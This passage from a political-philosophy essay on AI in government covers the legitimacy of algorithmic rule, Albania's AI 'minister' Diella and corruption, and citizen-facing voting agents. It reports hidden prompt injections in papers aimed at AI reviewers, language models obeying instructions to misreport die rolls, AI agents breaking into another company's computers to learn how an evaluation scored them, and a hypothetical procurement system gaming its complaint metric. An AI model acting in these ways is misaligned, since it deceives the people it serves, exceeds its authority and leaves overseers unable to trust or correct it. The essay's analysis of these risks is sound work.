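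Under European data protection law, someone who receives an automated decision can often contest it and ask for a person to review it. But the law gives citizens no say in whether an office should automate such decisions, which is the gap that concerns these critics. In February 2019, 36 people sat on two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester and discussed how much accuracy to give up for AI whose decisions can be explained. They generally wanted an explanation where a human decision-maker would have to give one. The organisers had not asked them whether public bodies should use AI for these decisions. In August 2020, British pupils protested after a formula set their exam grades while schools were closed, and the government abandoned those grades within days.

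Lafont's standard would be impossible to meet if citizens had to think about every formula in every office. The political theorist Robert Goodin has replied that deference comes in degrees, and that people should judge how much each arrangement demands. A reasonable compromise is for the public to debate whether to automate and what rule the program will apply, and for individuals to appeal against its results.

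### The right to use the system

A system can be fair even if the people who control it have no right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt, in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), object that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy while ignoring what political philosophers have written about it. They think these critics confuse legitimacy with things like fairness, accuracy or public approval. A security firm that held private trials for shoplifters would have no right to lock them up, even if it treated them all fairly and reached the right verdict every time.

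Legitimacy in this sense is a relation between those who have power and those who are subject to it, so judging it requires knowing who has the power. This can be difficult to establish when a ministry orders a system, a company builds and owns it, and a court uses it. The contract does not give the company the court's right to punish people. But if the company can change how the system calculates its scores without asking anyone, it has gained a share of the power to punish that no legislature gave it.

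### Volkov on duties that machines may not have

Danaher assumes that opacity counts against an algorithm much as it counts against a human ruler. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, denies this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Opacity does not make a government illegitimate by itself.
2. It does so when it leads to breaches of the duties that rulers owe the public, or of the public's rights.
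3. Algorithms do not seem to be subject to these duties and rights in the relevant sense.
4. So opacity does not count against rule by algorithm in the way that it counts against rule by people.

The first two steps are plausible. A defence minister who keeps a submarine's position secret does nothing wrong. If she conceals why her brother's firm won a contract, she breaks her duty to account for her decisions, and the losing firms cannot use their right to challenge the award. She is equally opaque in both cases, so the wrong must come from what her secrecy does to other people.

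The third step is more controversial. Only someone who can understand a duty and act on it can fail to fulfil it. A flood that destroys a farm does the farmer great harm but does not wrong him by leaving no explanation. If an algorithm is more like the flood than like the minister, it cannot wrong anyone by giving no explanation either. If machines came to understand duties and act on them, the usual standards would apply to them again.

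Volkov concludes that standards of legitimacy designed for human governments have less force for algorithms, both as objections to algocracy and as defences of it. Anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate needs a new reason. This does not show that algocracy is legitimate, because breaking no duties does not give something the right to rule.

The same premise may provide a new reason. A legitimate ruler has a right to command people, and it is hard to see how anything could have that right if it can owe them nothing in return. If so, an algorithm could not rule legitimately no matter how open it was, and Danaher's conclusion would be true for a reason other than opacity.

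The duties may also fall on the people who install the algorithm. A landlord whose automatic lock shuts out tenants at random owes them an explanation, even though the lock itself has no duties. Otherwise, any official could escape a duty by giving the work to a machine. Seth Lazar supports this view in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, where he argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether those who have power over them are using it legitimately. Those in power must therefore be able to explain their decisions and the computer systems they use. On this view, a minister who cannot explain a system to the public should not use it to govern them.

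This answers Volkov as long as somebody is in charge of the system. A parliament that could switch off an algorithm and chooses not to is responsible for it, even if an earlier parliament installed it. His argument is strongest when nobody is in charge. Suppose a large majority gives an algorithm final authority and destroys every means of taking it back. Sixty years later, most of those voters are dead, and young people ask why they must obey. No official can change the system or answer for it, and if Volkov is right, the algorithm does not wrong these young people by giving no explanation. But the voters wronged them by subjecting them to a system that would never owe them an answer. This is a reason never to make such a delegation permanent.

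### Rulers far more capable than the ruled

Even if a machine explained its decisions, people might sometimes be unable to follow the explanation. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that political theory has always assumed a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. A citizen may struggle with a judge's 200-page opinion but can follow it with patience, because both have human minds. A far more capable machine might reason in ways that no human could follow, even with full access to its reasoning. Rost calls this incomprehensibility and distinguishes it from opacity, which better tools or new laws might fix.

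The risk score COMPAS was opaque only because the company kept its method a trade secret. The method was a fairly simple statistical model that people could have understood. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the score in sentencing, but ruled that it could not determine the sentence and required warnings about its limits.

Rost proposes six requirements for any artificial system that governs people:

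- Legitimacy: there is a defensible reason why the system has authority, beyond its greater ability.
- Accountability: people can see what it does, demand justifications and impose penalties.
- Corrigibility: human institutions can correct it, limit it or shut it down.
- Non-domination: people can effectively contest its decisions, so that it has no unchecked power over them, even unused.
- Subsidiarity: it handles only what institutions closer to the people cannot.
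- Resilience: its failure does not bring down the rest of the government.

A system that fails any one of the six requirements is ruled out, a strict standard that Rost admits existing institutions do not fully meet. They still work because one safeguard can make up for another. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether prices are rising too fast, and appoint someone else. With a far more capable system, these safeguards would tend to fail together. Its overseers would be unable to judge its reasons, its answers to their questions or its performance, because all three judgments require the same ability to assess what it does.

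Rost then imagines a favourable case, in which the system tries to do its job, has a narrow task under a constitution, must be renewed regularly and can be overridden by humans. It still has basic problems with four of the six requirements. Better institutions might limit its scope and contain its failures. But Rost thinks it would take new political theory to explain how people could accept reasons they cannot understand, or be free under a power they cannot effectively contest.

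People might instead judge the system by its record, as Raz's account of authority allows. Rost finds this the most promising approach but sees two problems. The system might change society so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It might also predict which measures people would use to judge it, and influence them.

This may be too pessimistic, because people can often check answers they could not have found. A mathematician can verify a proof she would never have discovered, and doctors can test a drug without knowing how a computer came up with it. A government could limit a system to proposals that people can test, and might lose less of the system's ability than Rost expects. That would work better for drugs than for a new constitution. Rost considers only one system, but notes that several with different goals might check one another. People would then have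 to decide which to believe.

### What people may not hand over

The idea that some powers cannot be delegated is much older than AI. John Locke argued in 1689 that a legislature may not transfer its power to make laws, because the people gave that power to it alone. Later proposals differ on which powers cannot be delegated.

European law mostly limits automated decisions according to how they affect the person concerned. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or their personality. Its preamble says that humans must make the final decisions in court. Such rules are fairly easy to apply, but they can block decisions that would help people. A law could reduce this problem by letting a program approve benefit claims by itself but allowing only an official to refuse them.

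Sætra would reserve the choice of society's basic values for people. This line is harder to apply, because people often discover what they value only when they see what a policy makes them give up. Rost's requirements suggest a third line, that human institutions must keep the power to correct or end the arrangement and be able to use it without being as clever as the machine. This is the most important of the three, because people who keep that power can correct mistakes about the other two. It is not enough by itself, though, because repealing a bad rule cannot undo some of its harms, such as the years someone has spent in prison.

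An example from burglary sentencing shows how much the standards differ. Suppose a state is choosing between two programs. The first applies a table that the legislature has debated and published. The table sets 12 months for a burglary and adds four for each earlier conviction, so a man with three earlier convictions gets 24 months and can check the sum himself. The second is a model that a company trained on past cases. It gives the same man 31 months, and nobody can explain why.

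| Standard | Published table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| People can take part and understand | Met | Not met |
| People set the aims, watch the results and can step in | Met | Met if the legislature states the aims and can withdraw the model |
| Results are better than those of real judges | Unknown until tested | Met if independent tests show it |
| No official can treat the defendant as they please | Met | Met for judges, but the company may still have this power |
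| Reasons fit the law and are open to the public | Met | Not met unless a judge can supply them |
| Citizens can examine and contest the rule | Met | Hardly met |
| Whoever controls the rule has a right to punish | Met | Doubtful if the company controls the model |
| People can correct or end the arrangement | Met | Met if the state can do without the model |

The model is most likely to meet the standards based on results, but even these are difficult to apply. Researchers can test how well it predicts new burglaries, but no test can show that 31 months is the right punishment. The right punishment depends on whether the state punishes offenders to deter other people, to prevent offenders from committing more crimes while they are locked up, or because they deserve it. A legislature must settle this before it lets the model choose sentences.

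The table does well on almost every standard and can still be unjust. It gives the same 24 months to a man who stole food and to one who terrified a family in their beds. In 1987, American federal courts began using a far more detailed table, with 43 levels of seriousness and six categories of criminal record. It was largely binding until 2005, when the Supreme Court made it advisory. A rule can be legitimate because a legislature made it openly and can change it, and still need a judge who can depart from it.

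If judges can depart from the table, they regain some of the power over defendants that Sparks and Jayaram wanted to remove. Requiring them to give written reasons, which an appeal court can check, limits that power. A judge could still use a model's estimate of the risk of another burglary, provided that the defendant can see what raised his score and dispute it. The Wisconsin court did not meet this condition, because it warned judges that the method was secret but gave Loomis no means to challenge it.

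## Whether a machine can keep corruption out of government, 1988 to 2026

The case that machines can prevent corruption is easier to make than the case that they decide well, because it rests on the claim that a machine has no relatives to favour and is not swayed by bribes or threats. A program that picks the lowest bid for a road may judge builders less well than a committee of engineers, but it is an improvement on a committee that always gives the contract to a relative of the mayor.

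Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, has made this case more prominently than anyone. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* reports that he calls his country a nation of cousins and says that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and does not fear reprisals. Reprisals matter because an official who would never take money may still sign a bad contract if someone threatens his children.

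### Klitgaard's formula

In *Controlling Corruption* (1988), the American economist Robert Klitgaard summed up the conditions in which corruption thrives:

Corruption = monopoly + discretion − accountability

A clerk who issues building permits has a monopoly if builders can't get a permit from anyone else. He has discretion if he can decide as he likes who gets one. He is accountable if someone checks his decisions and can punish him for bad ones. A builder has most reason to bribe a clerk who has a monopoly and full discretion but no accountability.

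The formula is a checklist, since nobody can measure its three conditions in the same unit. A clerk with a monopoly but no discretion can usually still get a bribe by leaving a builder's file at the bottom of the pile until the builder pays. Without the power to delay, he would seem to have nothing to sell, and multiplying monopoly by discretion might then be more accurate than adding them.

Klitgaard's formula has no term for character. Plato wanted to ban his guardians from owning property so that they would have no motive to steal, but Klitgaard assumed that people would be greedy and frightened and looked at their opportunities for corruption. His approach is the better starting point for judging a machine in government, because people with ordinary motives will write its instructions, supply its data and carry out its decisions.

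### Bribes at the counter

Computers have reduced corruption most clearly in routine paperwork. In 2001 the Indian state of Karnataka opened kiosks where farmers could get copies of their land records, which they had previously had to get from village accountants. In a survey the next year, the Public Affairs Centre, a research group in Bangalore, found that about two-thirds of people who had used the old system had paid a bribe, compared with 3% of those who used the kiosks. Rama makes a similar claim for Albania. According to 24 Orë's *Rama*, he says that people once queued and paid a bribe for a birth certificate, and now get it free with a click. This is believable because everyone is entitled to a birth certificate, so no official has to decide who gets one.

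But in 2007, Solomon Benjamin and colleagues reported that bribes for land deals around Bangalore had grown after Karnataka computerised its land records, and that very large buyers had used the new system to acquire land. Both findings could be true. The survey covered copies of records, which a machine can print. Changing the owner's name on a record still required an official's approval, and that approval became more valuable as land prices rose.

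### A tender for a road

Running a public tender takes far more judgment than issuing a birth certificate. Suppose a city wants to rebuild a road for about €10 million and has a program check and rank the bids. Corruption can enter well before the program starts and well after it finishes.

| Step | How someone can cheat | What the program changes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Require something only one firm has | Nothing |
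| Inviting bids | Warn a friend early and set a short deadline | Little |
| Checking documents | Reject a rival over a missing stamp | A great deal |
| Ranking the bids | Give a friend's firm better marks | A great deal, if the weights are fixed in advance |
| Hearing appeals | Frighten the losers into withdrawing | Nothing |
| Building and paying | Accept thin asphalt, or approve extra costs | Little |

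The specification is the easiest place to cheat without breaking a rule. An official can require every bidder to own an asphalt plant within 20 kilometres of the road, knowing that only his friend's firm has one. The program then correctly excludes the other five firms. Cheating is also possible at the payment stage. A firm that expects to need €10 million bids €9 million, and the program picks it as the cheapest. A friendly inspector later approves €2 million of "unforeseen" work, so the city pays €11 million.

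In Klitgaard's terms, the program removes discretion from the committee that used to rank the bids, but not from the person who writes the specification. The program also needs an administrator, who gains new discretion because he can change its settings and the records it reads.

A calculation shows why this may matter. Suppose a briber must win over three members of a committee of five, and each member independently has a 10% chance of being for sale. The chance that at least three are for sale is

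10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or a little under 1%. If the city replaces the committee with a program and one administrator who is as likely to be for sale as any member was, the chance rises to 10%. A corrupt administrator could also alter every tender that year. The committee looks too good in this calculation, since its members may be related to one another or take orders from the same mayor. And software can keep a record of every change, which a committee's private conversations do not. The comparison therefore depends largely on whether anyone outside the administrator's office can read that record.

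Bidders can also influence a program without paying anyone. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers, by authors from 14 institutions, with hidden instructions in white or tiny type telling AI reviewers to give the paper a good review. A road-builder could hide similar instructions in its bid to try to make a language model favor it, as a bribed official would.

### Programs that look for corrupt officials

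A government can also use software to add accountability, by checking decisions people have made for signs of corruption. Since 2017, Brazil's federal audit court has used a program called Alice to read new tender notices and alert auditors to suspicious ones. The alerts help guard against corruption in the specification, a step that a ranking program does not affect, because an auditor can ask why the road-builder must own a plant within 20 kilometres.

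China tried a more ambitious system called Zero Trust, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies. It compared more than 150 government databases to find things like unusual property transfers, and could check satellite pictures to see whether a village had built a road it had paid for. The *South China Morning Post* reported in February 2019 that the system had identified 8,721 officials since 2012 for misconduct such as embezzlement and nepotism. Most of them kept their jobs after a warning or a light punishment.

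The trial covered about 30 counties and cities, roughly 1% of the country, and by 2019 several of them had switched the system off. A researcher on the project suggested that officials were uncomfortable with it. The newspaper also reported more defensible reasons. The system flagged suspects quickly but gave little explanation, so investigators had to build the case themselves, and some officials questioned its right to access so much data. The evidence comes from one newspaper report, so outsiders can't tell which reason mattered most. But whatever the reason, a program that detects corruption increases accountability only while the people it might catch can't turn it off.

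### Albania appoints a minister

Albania went beyond using software to detect corruption and gave a program an official title. The system, named Diella after the Albanian word for sun, started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

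On 11 September 2025 Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet, represented by an avatar of a woman in traditional dress. The EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, gives Diella's title as State Minister for Artificial Intelligence. Albania hopes to join the Union by 2030, and corruption in public contracts is one of the main obstacles. Tirana Times (2025) reported that Rama promised Diella would oversee all public procurement and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption".

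According to El País, Rama told critics that the government was not delegating the responsibility to govern or to take final decisions. Diella would process data and give quick answers, which he said it did better than people. This is hard to reconcile with his promise that tenders would be clean. If officials take the final decisions, they can still favour a cousin after reading Diella's answer. Rama could keep his promise only by binding officials to that answer, which would be the delegation he denied.

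Parliament approved the cabinet on 18 September, in a session where the government played a recorded speech by the avatar. The speech was scripted to say that the avatar had no personal ambitions or interests. Opposition members asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

The president's decrees of 12 and 15 September made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Despite the ceremony, they did not appoint a machine. Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril wrote in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was not really part of the government. He also warned that putting such a system in charge of procurement would allow corruption on a new scale, a warning that assumed Diella would actually take charge.

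### The arrests at the agency

In December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime, known as SPAK, acted against eight people in an investigation of AKSHI, putting the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. According to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025), the prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a group that rigged the agency's tenders. They allege that the group chose winners in advance, used other companies as sham bidders, and threatened competitors until they withdrew their appeals.

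Prosecutors later alleged kickbacks that included cash hidden in wine boxes, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which relays an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and money.

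These are all allegations. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials but had not indicted them or anyone else in the case, and no court had found them guilty. The tender for Diella's development was not among those under suspicion. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published in El País Uruguay, adds that there was no sign that anyone had used Diella's platform for wrongdoing.

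The scandal still bears on the argument for incorruptible machines, because the agency accused of selling contracts controls the system that was supposed to stop such sales. In January 2026 the Romanian channel Antena 3, relaying *The New York Times*, raised the possibility that someone could program Diella to ignore certain evidence or give it incomplete data. Nobody has shown that this happened. But if a corrupt agency did it, the tenders would look more honest than before, because the public would see what looked like an impartial machine approving each winner.

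A ranking program would also be unlikely to detect the alleged methods. If three of the six bidders secretly work for a fourth, the program compares six sets of documents as if all six bidders were competing. If a competitor withdraws an appeal because someone has threatened him, the program records only the withdrawal. According to the prosecutors, the group frightened other bidders, and Rama's correct point that nobody can frighten a machine does not address that.

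People found the suspected crimes. Andi Hoxhaj, a law lecturer at King's College London, told El País that SPAK leads the fight against high-level corruption and that it was too early to judge Diella. He told *The New York Times* that the government had not tried to interfere with the investigation of the agency. SPAK has also accused Belinda Balluku, then Rama's deputy, of breaking the rules on equal treatment in tenders, which she denies. An independent prosecutor who can investigate a deputy prime minister adds accountability at a level that no program for checking bids could reach.

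### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure without a constitutional basis. In November 2025 the court agreed to a full hearing, as NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reported. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

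According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the majority held that the disputed passages were addressed to one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule that the court can review in the abstract. It also held that these members had no standing to dispute other institutions' powers, because nobody had taken any power from them. The majority did not decide whether a government may have an AI minister.

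In reaching this result, the judges described Diella as a platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently, and they found nothing in the decrees that made it a member of the cabinet. They said that technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official, and that the official remains responsible for whatever he does with it. They added that public bodies which use AI need a clear legal basis, human oversight, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data.

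Two judges dissented, 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports. They thought the court should have decided the main question, because a minister has to be a human being who carries political and legal responsibility. They did not accept that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of image.

Under the majority's description, the official with the legal power has to answer for the decision, which settles the opposition's question about whom to arrest, at least in principle. The description also removes most of what was special about the appointment, because if Diella cannot hold power, the people who do hold it can still favor relatives, take bribes or be intimidated. The dissenters have the stronger argument about the title, though. A government that calls a program a minister encourages citizens to blame the program for decisions that officials are legally responsible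 for.

### Diella's work after a year

By Diella's first anniversary, it had answered many questions from the public, but no one had shown that it had awarded any contracts. In March 2026 Rama set 2027 as the target for completing the move to AI in procurement, NOA's *Rama* (2026) reported. By May, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, he was telling the public that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had approved them, and that construction could begin. In September the head of the Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that the specifications had only just been finished. The network concluded that Diella's role in tenders remained unclear.

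The German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025, in an analysis quoted by Antena 3, that Diella, the AI minister, had made public procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, although the system that was supposed to do this did not exist yet. The same report suggests that nobody can measure how much corruption Diella has prevented, because it was designed for prevention rather than detection. But once Diella takes part in tenders, researchers could compare them with earlier ones by how many had a single bidder, how far prices exceeded estimates, and how often costs rose after the award.

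Rama says that the number of winning companies has risen relative to the number of tenders, which he takes as a sign of wider access to public contracts. But one owner can win through several companies, so the figure means little unless the government also publishes who owns them.

By November 2026 Rama had changed the plans, announcing a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement tasks alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he also says that the process will not take place behind a screen and that losing bidders will be able to check every page by hand. This concession is important because losing bidders have a strong reason to look for mistakes, and if they can check the file they don't have to trust the machine or the agency that runs it, though checking will protect them only if they can complain safely.

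The other change is a central body that will run tenders for other public institutions and use AI to analyse risks and prepare documents. Rama says ministries and ministers no longer have anything to do with tenders. In Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, he also promises that firms will stop submitting piles of papers, because Diella will keep a virtual file on each of them. Clerks will then have fewer chances to reject a bid over a missing stamp. But Klitgaard's formula gives a reason for caution. One body will have a monopoly where many offices had small ones, and whoever can edit a firm's file can shut that firm out of every tender in the country. A specialised staff that auditors watch closely could still be less corrupt than dozens of unmonitored ministries.

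Rama now describes a tender run entirely by AI as a dream that the government is working on. More than a year after announcing a machine that would award contracts, the government has not built it, so Albania has not yet tested whether a machine can award them honestly.

### Cheating through a machine

Having a program may also make the officials who control it behave worse. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues examined this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, September 2025). Participants in their experiments saw a die roll and reported the result, and they earned more for reporting a higher number, which tempted them to lie.

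Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a program report for them, and the researchers varied how people instructed it. One group wrote explicit rules, such as which number to report when the die showed a two. Another chose examples for the program to learn from, taken from earlier participants who had been honest or had cheated. A third set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

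| How people reported the die rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through examples | About half |
| Through a dial for accuracy or profit | 12% to 16% |

The pattern was similar whether people had to use the program or could choose to. The likely explanation for the pattern is that a vague instruction makes it easier to avoid feeling like a liar. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program and doesn't have to put the lie in writing, as they would with a rule like "when you see a two, report a six".

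Officials could steer a procurement program in similarly indirect ways. A minister might never write that his cousin's firm should win, yet feel comfortable telling the staff to give more weight to "local experience", or to train the program on past contracts that "went well", most of which went to his cousin. To reduce the temptation, a government could require written rules and publish them. Among the participants who used a program, those who had to state their rules cheated least.

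In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and either a human or a language model carried them out. When told to cheat as much as possible, the human agents obeyed between roughly a quarter and two-fifths of the time, although refusing could cost them money. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obeyed in most cases, and some nearly always did. Warnings against cheating made the models less likely to obey. The most effective warning was a specific ban on misreporting, placed in the user's own message, but a corrupt user would be unlikely to include one.

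These experiments involved small sums and strangers on the internet, while a rigged tender involves millions of euros, several accomplices and a risk of prison. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. The comparison with people still suggests that human staff are a safeguard against corruption. A corrupt minister needs engineers, clerks and accountants to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. Officials went along with Robodebt for years, so this protection is unreliable, but replacing staff with a program that obeys every instruction removes it altogether.

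### Machines that exceed their authority

A program that always obeyed would at least have no aims of its own, as the avatar's speech to parliament promised. Events in 2026 made that harder to believe about the most capable systems. Reuters reported in September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A month earlier METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, had described how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during an evaluation. The agents seem to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

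Corruption usually means the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, and there is no evidence that these systems acted for money or to favour anyone. They seem to have pursued a goal from their training or their task by means that nobody had approved. The difference may not matter much to a citizen, since in both cases a decision-maker entrusted with power for one purpose uses it for another.

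A procurement system could go wrong in this way without any dramatic escape. Suppose the government judges it by how few bidders complain. It might learn to exclude firms that have complained before, because they are likely to do so again. Complaints would fall, as the government wanted, but the honest firms with the best reasons to complain would lose their chance of a contract. No official would have asked for this, and an investigator looking for bribes would find none.

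Officials stay honest partly because they are afraid of losing their jobs or going to prison. If a machine fears no reprisal, these threats can't deter it. Klitgaard's accountability can work on it only through the people who decide what the system may do, who can be punished if they decide carelessly. They can also limit the damage in advance. A program that can read the six bids and write a ranking, but cannot edit the firms' files, change its own settings or release a payment, has few ways to exceed its authority, and the city can compare its ranking with the bids before anyone signs.

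## Systems that help citizens decide instead of deciding for them, 2018 to 2026

A program that only ranks bids leaves the final decision to the city, in practice to its officials. Since 2018 several researchers have designed systems that would serve ordinary citizens instead. These range from software that votes on a person's behalf to software that only writes up what people have said, so they differ greatly in how much they leave the citizen to decide.

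### Lechterman's three futures

In *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), an essay reprinted by Interaksyon, Theodore Lechterman describes three ways AI might enter politics. Chatbots could run for office, each citizen could have a personal agent that takes part in lawmaking, or algorithms could rule without people. He recommends none of them and would rather use AI to support human politics.

A chatbot called Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built another, called SAM, with similar hopes. A chatbot doesn't tire, is hard to bribe, and could talk to all its constituents at once. But chatbots make up facts, hackers can attack them, and nobody can follow how they reach their answers. Better technology may fix these faults. However, people also expect politicians to supervise staff, care about their constituents and take responsibility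 for what they do, and a chatbot would lose nothing if it were voted out.

The physicist César Hidalgo proposed the personal agents, which would let people influence every law without spending much time on politics. The laws would reflect far more of what people think than a vote for one candidate can. Lechterman objects that politicians do more than pass on preferences, and that paying a few people to do this skilled work frees everyone else for other jobs. Candidates also need votes from all kinds of constituents, while educated people with time to spare would probably train better agents than their neighbours. The experts who design the agents would hold the real power, and the obvious way to authorise it is to elect them, which would bring back the representatives the agents were supposed to replace.

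Lechterman uses "algocracy" more narrowly than Danaher, for a system that governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. It would know what citizens want but need not do it. He argues that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have a duty to accept such a ruler if it reliably produced better results. He doubts that an appeal to equality would rebut this argument, because a machine is not a fellow citizen who has risen above the others. A more promising objection is that people want to recognise their society as their own work, though he admits that many might trade this for a large reduction in injustice.

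He prefers AI that supports human judgment, and he criticizes this option least. But "support" can mean anything from a dictionary to an adviser whom nobody dares to contradict.

### Hidalgo's personal agents

Hidalgo presented his agents in a 2018 talk, transcribed in Amara's *A bold idea to replace politicians*. He thinks direct democracy fails because people lack time and attention. In the two years of the 114th US Congress, the House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000, and over 300 became law. Online voting does not solve this. Madrid has let its residents decide how to spend about €30 million, but Hidalgo points out in *Augmented Democracy* that few proposals there get more than a few dozen votes.

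His agents would work as follows:

1. A citizen gives the agent data. Some of it comes from questionnaires and from correcting the agent's mistakes, and some from records of what the citizen reads, buys and posts.
2. The citizen chooses a prediction algorithm from an open market and can change it at any time.
3. The algorithm combines the data with the text of a bill and predicts how the citizen would vote. It might also show which data led to the prediction.
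4. The citizen can leave the agent on autopilot, approve each vote, or choose something in between.

Lechterman describes the agents as negotiating with one another over legislation. In Hidalgo's own, simpler account, the agents vote on a bill. If too few support it (say 30%, with 25% against and 45% abstaining), somebody rewrites it and the agents vote again, until it has enough support. Later, an algorithm might draft laws to reach a chosen level of approval.

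He wants universities, libraries and charities to run unofficial versions of the system with non-binding votes, and does not propose to replace parliaments. He thought the technology of the time was too poor for anything more. His partial answer to the worry about kingmakers is that citizens would store their own data and many suppliers would compete, as they do with e-mail. But if most people picked the same popular algorithm, its mistakes would affect millions of votes in the same way.

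Language models have since made the predictions easier. In 2024 Hidalgo and two colleagues reported that such models predicted Brazilians' policy choices better than a rule that assumed people agree with their side's candidate on everything. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used a model to predict people's views on three policies from 45-minute interviews, and its predictions were right 82% of the time on average.

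Whether 82% is good enough depends on where the mistakes fall. Suppose 55% of citizens support a bill. If the agents are right about 82% of its supporters and 82% of its opponents, they will cast

0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.18 ≈ 0.53

of their votes in favour, and the bill passes as it should. Now suppose they are right about 75% of supporters and 90% of opponents. Their overall accuracy is still about 82%, but the share in favour becomes

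0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.10 ≈ 0.46

and the bill fails. A test that reports only overall accuracy would miss the difference.

Citizens who approve each vote the agent recommends still make the binding decision, with the usual risk that they stop checking the recommendations. Citizens who put the agent on autopilot can only correct it or switch it off, so its judgment replaces theirs. Hidalgo starts from the premise that people are too busy to read 300 laws, which makes autopilot the likelier choice because they are also too busy to check a prediction for each law.

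### What people would think after hearing others

The writer Jamie Susskind has explored the idea of a "data democracy", in which a government would learn what people want from their daily data. Lechterman objects that records of behaviour are a doubtful guide to what people value. Someone who spends every evening on angry posts and impulse purchases may wish they did neither, and might be appalled by a government that treated these habits as instructions. Hidalgo's questionnaires and corrections reduce the problem by letting people say what they want.

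Agents that vote on people's behalf do not help when those people have yet to find out what they want. Suppose a woman drives to work, reads motoring magazines and has opposed every cycle lane her town has proposed. Her agent votes against the next one. At a public meeting she would have heard a teacher describe two pupils who had been hit by cars on that road, and she might have changed her mind, or persuaded the teacher that a crossing would be safer. The agent could be right about all her past opinions and still cast a vote she would have regretted.

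A more advanced agent might predict what she would think after the meeting, if its makers had records of how discussion changed other people's views. But she could not explain the vote cast in her name, and the teacher would never hear about the crossing. Lafont's objection to arrangements that bypass citizens applies even when the prediction is correct.

### A redistribution rule that players voted on

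Another approach lets a machine design a policy but leaves people to accept or reject it. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested this at the AI company DeepMind with an investment game. Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common fund. One player always receives ten coins, and the others receive between two and ten. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

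Three familiar rules reflect different ideas of fairness. Suppose a rich player contributes five of ten coins, and three poor players each contribute both their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Rich player gets back | Each poor player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to the coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
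| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing, and the libertarian rule preserves the gap between rich and poor. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player gets back only half of the five coins he puts in, so he has little reason to contribute and the fund shrinks.

The researchers first trained programs to imitate how earlier players had contributed and voted. An AI system then tested rules on these programs and learned which rules won the most votes. Its final rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

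New players tried the AI's rule for ten rounds and a rival rule for ten, then voted on which to use again for real money. The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares, 61% against the libertarian rule and about 55% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the money themselves and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63% preferred the AI's rule to these human referees.

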